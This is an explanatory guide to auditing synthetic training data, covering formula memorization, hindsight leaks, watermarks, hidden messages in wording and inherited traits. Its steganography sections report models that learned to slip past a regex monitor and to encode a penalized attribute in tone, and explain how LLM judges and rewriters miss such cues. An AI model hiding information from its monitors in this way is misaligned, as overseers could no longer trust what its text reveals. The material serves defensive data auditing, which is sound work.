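A formula can also be more precise than its source allows. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models could write a published formula without seeing any data. For each of 118 research problems, they gave 14 models the quantity to predict and a list of the input variables with their units, descriptions and typical ranges. Each model wrote five formulas, and an LLM judge compared them with the best published one, ignoring the fitted constants. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five matched.

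The models recalled the formula in 31.7% of the 1,652 combinations of model and problem. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 15.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the highest, at 44.1%. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, and no model recalled any of another 46. If a generator writes exercises in which it claims to derive one of those 11 formulas from measurements, a correct result is almost no evidence that it used the measurements.

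An expert can sometimes guess a formula from its variables, so a match does not always show that a model memorized it. When Huang and colleagues ran the same test on AI Feynman, a set of mostly textbook equations, ten models reproduced 58.8% on average, compared with 28.3% for the research problems. The gap could be due to more exposure to the textbook equations or to their being easier to derive.

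Their other experiment is a better-matched comparison. They added new terms to published formulas and hid the altered laws in simulators that the models could query for data. The models recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time on the 11 problems that every model had recalled, and 61% of the time on the 46 that none had recalled. In both groups, they recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of cases. Familiarity apparently helped the models recover the published part but hardly helped with the new terms.

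### Leaks that survive renaming

Developers often mask names to stop a model recognizing a case, but a model can still recognize a formula without them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test on five episodes in which someone could reinterpret existing evidence, three from the history of science and two constructed for the test. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick the reinterpretation from two candidates, so guessing would score 50%. The test used three versions of each episode, one with the usual names, one with every identifier renamed, and one that also had the statistics removed.

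| Episode | Named | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity stayed at 100% because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognizable even when its symbols are renamed. A keyword filter for "Lorentz" or "relativity" would miss the renamed version, and so would an exact match on the formula if *v* had become *k*. A formula filter should standardize variable names before comparing expressions.

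The paper interprets the overall fall from 87% to 48% as a sign that the model was remembering the episodes instead of judging them. This is doubtful because accuracy fell even further, from 83% to 25%, on the constructed episodes, which the model presumably had no memory of. Renaming evidently made the task harder in some other way too, perhaps by making the descriptions difficult to follow. The test also repeated each episode only 12 times, and repeating an episode is a poor substitute for testing more episodes. The relativity result still holds despite these problems, since the model got it right every time.

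Masking has also worked poorly on economic data. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models still recalled past values after masking and after being told to respect a cutoff. *MemTrial* (2026), which had models choose investment portfolios, reports that hiding the dates did not remove the models' advantage in the months before their training cutoffs.

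### Right answers after wrong working

A worked solution shows the reviewer unusually clearly what its writer could support. If the steps lead to a wrong answer but the last line gives the right one, that answer may have come from somewhere else.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives an example from the AIME mathematics competition. The question asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, and the answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms. Claude's working ended with 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671. Claude then wrote that they add up to 237, which is the correct answer to the question. Anthropic thought this suggested memorization.

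The true *q* is much higher than the 1/1000 (10 bits) suggested by AIME's answer range of 0 to 999, because a model that had worked out the right answer internally and then written a faulty explanation could have produced the same text. Nobody can say how much higher. Two lines before its answer, Claude had correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, which gives 109 + 128 = 237. Claude's only real mistake was to subtract the empty set, which its count had already excluded.

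The odd solution was valuable mainly as a reason to search the training data, which provided better evidence. Anthropic's search found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that had passed several filters, including one for near-copies.

This check is easy to misapply to synthetic mathematics, because many developers generate several solutions to each problem and keep only those with the right final answer. Suppose a generator without any leak writes 100,000 faulty solutions, and one in 1,000 reaches the right answer by luck. The answer filter keeps those 100 and discards the other 99,900. A reviewer who has only the finished dataset sees the 100 right answers after faulty working but not the 99,900 wrong ones, and could mistake luck for a leak. The developer should therefore count how many faulty solutions reach right and wrong answers before filtering.

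### Forecasting questions written with hindsight

Developers who train models to forecast need thousands of questions with known answers. They can have a generator use recent news to write questions that someone could have asked a year earlier. As in the ether exercise, hindsight can affect which questions the generator writes and how it words them.

In the port example, a generator might write, "Will the new crane open before 15 September?" A person asking in May would more naturally choose the end of a month or season as the deadline. The odd deadline reveals the opening date, even though the question contains no claim.

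*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in one news-based dataset, because the questions contained shortcuts. Developers can run the same test by training a small classifier on the wording alone and comparing its accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer. Adding slightly altered questions that resolve the opposite way makes the wording less informative, but this is only a partial remedy because the topics still come from later news.

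The choice of topics can leak information that no single question contains. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shut down. Before the shutdown, it would have been reasonable to ask about the company's revenue for a later quarter, and the answer would have been zero. But journalists write little about defunct companies, so a generator working from later news is unlikely to ask. A student trained on the resulting questions could learn that any company it is asked about is still in business.

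Open deadlines cause a similar problem, as *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* points out. If a dataset compiled in 2026 includes only questions with known answers, "Will the port close before 2030?" can appear in it only if the port has already closed or something has ruled out its closing. The answer to most such questions will be yes. The developer can avoid this by keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed, whichever way they resolved.

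## Checking for information encoded in word choice and format

A text can carry information that it never states. If "large" and "big" would do equally well in a sentence, the choice between them can carry one bit. Twenty such choices can carry twenty bits, enough to pick out one customer among a million. The choice between numbers and dashes in a list can carry information in the same way. A choice carries less if one option is much more common. A writer who normally picks "large" nine times in ten, and keeps to that proportion, can convey a little under half a bit each time.

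A keyword list checks whether each word is permitted, and all of these words are. Banning "large" would still leave the generator thousands of other free choices. Such a cue can also arise without anyone planning it. A generator with access to a bank's loan decisions might use "job" slightly more often for rejected applicants and "employment" slightly more often for the others, and a student could learn the connection.

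### How much a test on the text can find

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated its detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Ordinary texts follow a distribution *C*, texts with a message follow a distribution *S*, and the detector has to decide which of the two produced a given text. Cachin measured the difference by the relative entropy

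*D* = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂[*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)],

where the sum covers every possible text *x*. If *D* is zero, the distributions are identical, and no test on the text alone can do better than guessing. If *D* is small, a detector that never flags an ordinary text must miss at least a share 2^(−*D*) of the texts with a message. At 0.001 bits, that is 99.9% of them.

A developer can test a whole dataset, and the divergences of independent samples add up. Suppose an ordinary generator picks "large" over "big" half the time, and one encoding a message picks it 52% of the time. Each choice contributes about 0.0012 bits of divergence. In 100 choices, we would expect 52 uses of "large" instead of 50, but the standard deviation is 5, so the difference could easily be chance. In 10,000 choices, we would expect 5,200 instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is 50, so the count is four standard deviations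 too high, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The divergence grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of one point would need 40,000 choices for the same result. This leads to the square-root law, under which someone with 100 times as much text can alter only 10 times as many choices at the same risk of detection. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement with the law in experiments on digital images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves it for sources in which each element depends only on the one before. A developer should test texts in large batches, because a message must take up a smaller share of a larger dataset to remain as hard to detect.

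The law assumes that whoever hides the message can't reproduce the ordinary distribution exactly. That is reasonable for photographs, because nobody knows their distribution. But a language model computes the probability of every next token, so anyone who runs it has access to the distribution of its output. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 hiding methods and 60 countermeasures, and describe a shift from heuristic methods to provably secure ones.

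Detection also requires a baseline for ordinary text. In the example above, someone had to know that the normal share of "large" was 50% and not 52%. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this becomes circular for models' written reasoning, because collecting a reference set of innocent texts requires already knowing which texts are innocent. The baseline also differs between models.

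### A watermark in 200 words

A watermark is a harmless encoded cue that a model's developer adds to recognize the model's text later. In the method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the model slightly favours a random part of the vocabulary at each step. A secret key and the preceding words determine which part. If it is always half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words. Suppose a text contains 130. The z-test, which *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes in its general form, divides the excess by the standard deviation:

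*z* = (130 − 100)/√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 4.2.

An unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times, so someone with the key can detect the mark immediately. A word filter will never detect it, because every word is ordinary and the favoured half of the vocabulary keeps changing, so no single word becomes suspiciously common.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 for a threshold of *z* = 4. At that rate, a developer who tested a million unmarked texts would get about 30 false alarms. The true rate can be higher, because the normal curve only approximates the count of favoured words. An exact calculation for 130 favoured words out of 200 gives odds of about 1 in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival method, reports that the z-test's false-positive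 rate was always above its nominal level. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), the scores of unmarked model text also departed from the normal curve, because the words in real text are not independent of the favoured sets.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested their watermark detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and its false-positive rate never exceeded the nominal rate. But on watermarked answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, the detector identified only 63.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even with the watermark key.

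TextSeal watermarks text by using a key to replace only the random numbers that the model would have used to pick each word. Each word keeps its original probability on average, so without the key, any single word choice has the same distribution as in unmarked text (a divergence of zero). Repeated phrases can disturb this match over a longer text. A test that uses the key can easily find the watermark in the same text.

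Developers of training data are likely to encounter text watermarks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 mark their text from launch. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) adds that the mark carries no information about the user. The mark is sparse in factual passages and code because the model has few free word choices. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

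The same limit applies to other cues in wording. *TextSeal* builds on a type of watermark whose expected score exceeds the average for unmarked text by at least 0.64 times the text's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about its next words. A dataset of short arithmetic answers therefore has much less room for a hidden message than a dataset of stories.

### Marks that reach the student

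A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs, then fed it watermarked text and checked whether it predicted the words the watermark favours more often than expected.

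When 5% of the training data was marked, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a student trained on no marked data would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. The test worked even though the testers used new marked texts instead of the ones the student had trained on. They needed about 10% marked data when they could read only the student's answers and not its probabilities. If they had the original marked texts, 1% was enough, whether or not they could see the probabilities.

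The student learns that certain words tend to follow certain short sequences, rather than learning the key, so it shows the mark only after sequences like those in its training data. Marks that depended on one preceding word left very strong traces, while those that depended on four left hardly any. The traces were also much weaker when a student trained on marked English text answered in other languages.

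These tests can produce false positives. In one version, the testers prompted a student with marked text and scored its answers. A student that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ when the scoring included repeated sequences and those already in the prompt. Excluding both raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for a clean student.

Further training on human text weakened the traces but did not remove them. With 10% marked data, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that student models lose the ability to write watermarked text after fine-tuning on normal text. The two results are compatible because a bias too weak to detect in one answer can still be detected across many thousands of predictions.

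The experiment in *TextSeal* is closer to how developers now make training data. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to mathematics problems under three watermarks, one of them SynthID, the method Anthropic adapted for Claude. The researchers discarded solutions that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on about 2,000 to 2,400 of the rest. The student picked up all three watermarks. Its accuracy on GSM8K was between 75.2% and 79.9%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unmarked solutions. A developer would not have noticed the watermarks from the quality filter or the benchmark score.

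A student model can pick up a mark without being trained on the marked model's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students trained only on another model's scores picked up its mark in the format of their answers and their choice of solution method, and the mark remained detectable after further training. A developer who screens only the generated text would miss this route, much as a word filter on Talkie's training text would miss the influence of its modern judge.

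### Can models hide messages, and can anyone tell?

All of these tests depend on a key or a known mark. Finding an unknown message is much harder.

Anwar and colleagues review earlier studies in which models hid messages after prompting or fine-tuning. Models have also learned to conceal information without being told to. In one study, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a regular expression as its monitor learned to replace the banned expressions with others that the monitor missed. A developer who rewards a generator for passing a word filter could cause the same problem.

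Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the decision, while finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The researchers penalized any mention of nationality but rewarded summaries whose tone reflected it. The model predicted the decision from these summaries with about 90% accuracy.

The researchers then gave the summaries to the original model, which had not had this training. It predicted the decision with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model in that test, because any capable model can recognize a negative tone. But the summaries did not help the trained model identify the applicant's nationality at all. A reviewer who asked only "Does this text reveal nationality?" could have passed a dataset that fully preserved the bias.

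LLM judges usually look for text that seems suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that these judges can miss hidden messages that look normal and can flag strange wording that is a harmless result of training. They instead compare how much the text helps two readers, one that may know the code and a trusted model of similar ability that does not. If access to the text raises the first reader's accuracy by *I*₁ and the second's by *I*₂, the steganographic gap is *I*₁ − *I*₂.

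They tested this on six cues they had planted in loan summaries. For each cue, the reader trained on it predicted every decision correctly, while the outsider scored between 48% and 74%. But a gap can also arise because the style is unfamiliar to the outsider. For one of the cues, asking the outsider to restate each summary in its own style before predicting the decision raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%.

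The method also needs a reader that has the code and a task that depends on the message, and a developer checking an ordinary generated dataset may have neither. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, are another option, but a developer who buys text from another company usually can't access those activations.

An accidental cue is easier to look for, since the developer often knows which information must stay out of the data. The developer can label each text with the protected attribute, such as nationality, and train a small classifier to predict it from word counts and formatting. With two equally common labels and 1,000 texts kept aside for testing, guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so a score of 55% would be worth investigating. It might still have an innocent explanation, such as a real difference in the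 applicants' jobs. The test can detect only the attributes that the developer thought to label.

### Rewriting with a second model

A developer who can't find a cue can try to destroy it by having a second model rewrite every text. Anwar and colleagues tested this on their six planted cues with two prompts. In the mild prompt, they told the rewriter to keep all details. In the aggressive one, they also told it to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often a reader trained on each cue correctly predicted the loan decision after rewriting. Before rewriting, the reader scored 100%, and guessing would score 50%.

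| Cue | Where it sits | After mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals or lower case in headings | Format | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Format | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral or sceptical assessment | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

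The mild rewriter fully removed only the cue in active and passive voice. The aggressive rewriter weakened all the cues in format and wording, but the reader's score of 38% means the text still carried information, because reversing each answer would make the reader right 62% of the time.

Cues in meaning survived rewriting because a rewriter is supposed to preserve meaning. If one summary presents an applicant's degree as a strength and another presents it as overqualification, a faithful rewrite of each will keep the difference, since removing it would change what the summary says about the applicant.

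Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content. An LLM judge found that it had lost or altered relevant details in 16% of the texts (12% to 24% depending on the cue), compared with 3% for mild rewriting. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". The mistakes also biased the summaries toward acceptance, because vague wording had removed some of the reasons for rejection. On summaries without any planted cue, the outsider's accuracy after aggressive rewriting rose from 71% to 74% on accepted applications but fell from 67% to 59% on rejected ones. A student trained on the rewritten texts could learn these mistakes.

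Theory suggests that even a little rewriting can disrupt some hidden messages. According to Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, the number of errors needed to break a message not protected by a secret key grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. But a training dataset may only need to convey one bit, such as which group to favour, and can repeat it in every item. Suppose that 101 texts all carry the same bit and that a reader can recover it from each rewritten text with 61% accuracy, independently of the others. A majority vote would then be right about 99% of the time.

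A simple script is safer than a model for removing formatting cues. It can put all headings in the same case, use one style of list, and remove invisible characters and extra spaces without changing any figures. The developer then needs a model only to rewrite cues in wording, and can check every number and name in the result against the original.

Developers have also used rewriting to test for hidden messages. When evaluating Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model paraphrase reasoning written by a trained model, then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy did worse, that would suggest the original wording carried something useful. Anwar and colleagues object that the second copy might do worse because the paraphrases lost ordinary content, or do equally well because the hidden message survived. Using planted cues,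 they show that both can happen, although cues that arise by accident may be weaker and easier to remove.

Anwar and colleagues had more success with a rewriter trained for the purpose. In a coin-flip task, another model had learned to use code words for heads and tails in its reasoning. They rewarded the rewriter for closing the gap between what the model that knew the code and an outsider could learn from the reasoning, as long as the answers of the model that knew the code did not change. This nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden information readable to the outsider. Such rewriting could put protected information in a form that a judge or even a keyword list can find, though it doesn't remove the information from the dataset. But training the rewriter required a model that already knew the code.

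A rewriter also makes its own word choices. Anthropic expects a complete rewrite to remove Claude's watermark, but notes that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A developer who uses Claude to rewrite another model's text may therefore replace that model's watermark with Claude's, and add any other habits of Claude's as well.

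## Checking for traits inherited from the generating model

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues named in 2025, can pass a trait from a generator to its student even when nobody has encoded anything on purpose. The researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's first message, to give a generator a preference for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. According to Gisler and colleagues' summary, the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. A generator that had become broadly misaligned also passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

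Few developers train models on random numbers. The dolphin experiment by Gisler and colleagues is a better test of a content filter because it used ordinary English sentences and fixed the meaning of each one.

### Paraphrases that pass the filters

GPT-4.1 nano was both the generator and the student. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A generator with a system prompt telling it to love one animal then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times, under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. As a control, a neutral generator with no system prompt did the same task.

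A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. The dolphin list had 33 words, including "ocean", "swim" and "fin". As a check, GPT-5-mini rescored a sample and rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Some of these were merely clumsy, such as one about "pill pill organizers".

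Comparing word counts did not expose the preference either. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin lover's paraphrases and once in the control's, but every use suited its sentence, as in a description of a sound wave.

Each student was trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then asked 50 questions about its favourite animal, each 200 times. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the animal.

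| Animal | Untrained model | Neutral generator | Animal-loving generator | Gain over neutral, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

The dolphin and eagle gains are large. The elephant and wolf gains are statistically significant, but the neutral generator's paraphrases alone raised the eagle's share by 5.3 points, so a change of two or three points is weak evidence of an inherited preference. The owl gain is not statistically significant. Earlier experiments with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no significant transfer.

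The intervals cover only variation between the 50 questions. They don't show how much the result would change if someone generated the data again and trained a new student. This could matter a good deal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in open models, the strength of transfer depended heavily on the random seed used to generate the data.

### Sentences hostile to the animal

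Gisler and colleagues effectively repeated the dolphin and eagle tests with new sentences in which Claude attacked the animal, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." If the first result came from pleasant associations that the filters had missed, paraphrasing insults should have weakened it.

The students picked up their generators' preferences from paraphrased insults. The dolphin-loving model's student named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control, and the eagle-loving model's student named eagles 12.8 points more often. Training on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults did not significantly change either preference, so the gains did not come from reading the word "dolphin" thousands of times.

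A few paraphrases softened or reversed the insult. For example, a sentence suggesting that ecosystems would benefit from reallocating dolphin budgets became a recommendation to redirect money towards dolphins. In the sample that the second judge checked, Gisler and colleagues found seven such cases, or 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases. At that rate, the 10,000-sentence training set would contain about 30. So few sentences seem unlikely to account for an 18-point gain, especially since sentences about software and microscopes produced about the same gain.

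However, that count includes only the changes the second judge flagged. Humans didn't systematically check the paraphrases, and Gisler and colleagues say they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning. They also tested only one model and only animal preferences. A generator told to love a different animal would have been a stricter control than one with no system prompt.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises the more general objection that the student of an owl-loving generator might learn to think of owls more often without learning to like them. The dolphin questions can't fully separate these possibilities. A developer would want to know about either, since a student that keeps bringing up one company would be a problem whether or not it liked the company.

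### How unrelated text can carry a preference

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations about when transfer should happen.

| Explanation | What carries the trait | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence tokens | Rare positions where generators with different traits would choose different tokens | Training that ignores those positions should stop most transfer |
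| Log-linear effects | Weak correlations spread across the dataset | Selecting existing texts should be enough, and other models may acquire the trait |
| Steering-vector distillation | Side effects of a shift in the generator's internal state | Traits that such a shift can't produce should not transfer, and transfer between different models should be weak |
| LoRA artefact | An odd solution that a cheap training method encourages | Training all the model's weights should prevent transfer |

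Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of traits to divergence tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that transfer mostly disappeared when the student's training skipped these tokens. An older explanation was that particular tokens are entangled, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". If entanglement were the whole explanation, a filter could stop the transfer by removing the entangled numbers, but Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer persisted without them.

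A screener can't easily use this result. Finding the divergence tokens requires comparing generators with different traits, and a screener with an unfamiliar dataset doesn't know which traits to compare.

The log-linear account comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a 2026 paper by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues. According to lecture notes from MIT, weak correlations in the training data can add up and amplify a tendency the student already had. Such a signal, like the slight bias towards "large" over "big", can be lost in the noise of 100 texts and still be strong across 10,000, so a reviewer who reads a small sample would probably find nothing. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of generated examples.

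This account also explains how the answer pairs selected from an existing dataset could make a student more sycophantic. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that these pairs also affected students unrelated to the model that scored the pairs.

### Learning the generator's steering vector

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations can change what the model writes about. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, and that a student model trained on the generator's output learns a similar vector.

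They calculated the generator's vector by running the same number prompts with and without the instruction to love cats:

*v* = average over prompts *x* of [*h*(cat prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*)],

where *h* stands for the model's activations. The student's vector is the average change in its activations after training. As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the same direction as the generator's. For a student trained on a neutral generator's numbers, the cosine between the vectors stayed at about 0.1.

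Two interventions support the idea that the vector helps cause the transfer. Removing the vector from the generator while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Much of the preference remains unexplained, and Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences that a steering vector could produce also tended to pass to students, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering worked for peacocks, but the student didn't acquire that preference after two passes over the training data. It did after ten.

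Divergence tokens are compatible with this account because they help locate the signal in the data, and the steering vector describes what the student learns from that signal.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) reported a result that is harder to explain with the steering-vector account. They trained a generator to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. They then had it answer general questions and removed prompts and answers containing words related to spelling or counting letters. A student trained on 11,000 of the remaining answers improved to 44.1%, while one trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. No system prompt they tried raised the original model above 29.8%.

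They also optimized a steering vector for the task. It scored 48.8% on counts up to 10 and 0% on counts from 11 to 15, while their best student scored 59.8% and 11.1%, respectively. This suggests that students can inherit more than a single vector in one layer can reproduce. However, they had trained only the attention layers of that student and its generator, an unusual choice that strengthened transfer.

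### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train the student. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. The rank, *r*, is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Developers use LoRA because it costs much less.

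Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. If this held generally, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

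It does not hold generally. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, and low ranks needed a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a generator with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

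With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect, and at the higher ranks it produced less transfer than using 25,800 examples twice. This fits the divergence-token account, since repeating a text adds no new divergence tokens.

Feng and colleagues suggest a different reason. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorize the examples. With more examples or tighter limits on the weights, it becomes easier to learn what the examples have in common, and acquiring a fondness for cats may be a simple way to do that. They found that penalties meant to keep a student close to the original model also strengthened transfer. A developer might well add such a penalty to try to prevent unwanted side effects.

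These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical result, because for each rank Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherent text. A developer who picked a learning rate for other reasons might see much less transfer. The figures still refute the claim that the effect requires LoRA. That dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, as Nief and colleagues note, and even an artefact of LoRA would affect many models.

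### When a trait does not transfer

A student model is much less likely to inherit a trait from its generator if the two were fine-tuned from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on answers from their letter-counting Qwen model. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning it.

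Using a generator from another model family is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that traits won't transfer. The selected preference pairs affected unrelated student models, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models even with number sequences. Open-ended text can also contain faint hints of a preference in its meaning, which any model might pick up.

Changing the system prompt can hide an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a generator that favored wolves, using one of three system prompts for each student, then tested every student with all three. The table shows the percentage of the time that the rank-32 students named the wolf. The untrained model named it 8.9% of the time.

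| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf almost every time when tested with that prompt, and almost never when tested with the Qwen prompt. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have missed this strong preference. Omitting the system prompt does not reliably prevent transfer. Nief and colleagues found that preferences for owls and wolves could still transfer through the formatting markers that surround every message.

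Weak traits are less likely to transfer, as the four animals that failed to steer suggest. But the data may still carry a trait when the student model is unaffected. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, two Llama models barely changed after standard training on numbers generated by an animal-loving model, but the preferences appeared when the researchers trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors.

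Some test questions can also fail to reveal a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the generating model's favourite animal when answering everyday questions.

One clean training run is weak evidence that a published dataset doesn't pass on traits from the generating model, because another developer may use the same data with a different rank, learning rate or prompt and get a different result.

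### Auditing the generator

In most of these experiments, the trait was easy to find in the generator but hard to find in its output. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the model given an animal-loving prompt named that animal about 98% of the time. Asking that generator a few questions would have revealed more than reading all 10,000 of its number sequences.

Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly and tracking where data came from. An auditor has to test the generator with the same settings that were used to generate the data. Without the dolphin prompt, GPT-4.1 nano named dolphins at its normal rate of 32%, so an audit of the plain model would have found nothing wrong.

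A useful record for each batch of data would include:

- The generator's version, its base model and any fine-tuning, since a student from the same base model is most at risk.
- The full system prompt and any examples in it.
- Every model that scored, selected or labelled the data. According to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge can pass on a preference through its choices between answers, so the judge needs an audit too.
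- Whether the student will train only on the generator's text or also on its probabilities for each token.

A generator's probabilities can carry much more information than its text alone. Dubiński and colleagues trained a generator to predict the output of a small, randomly built neural network, then trained students on the generator's unrelated word lists and answers. The predictions of a student trained on the generator's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's output. Those of a student trained only on the text explained none of it, although that student learned to answer in the right format.

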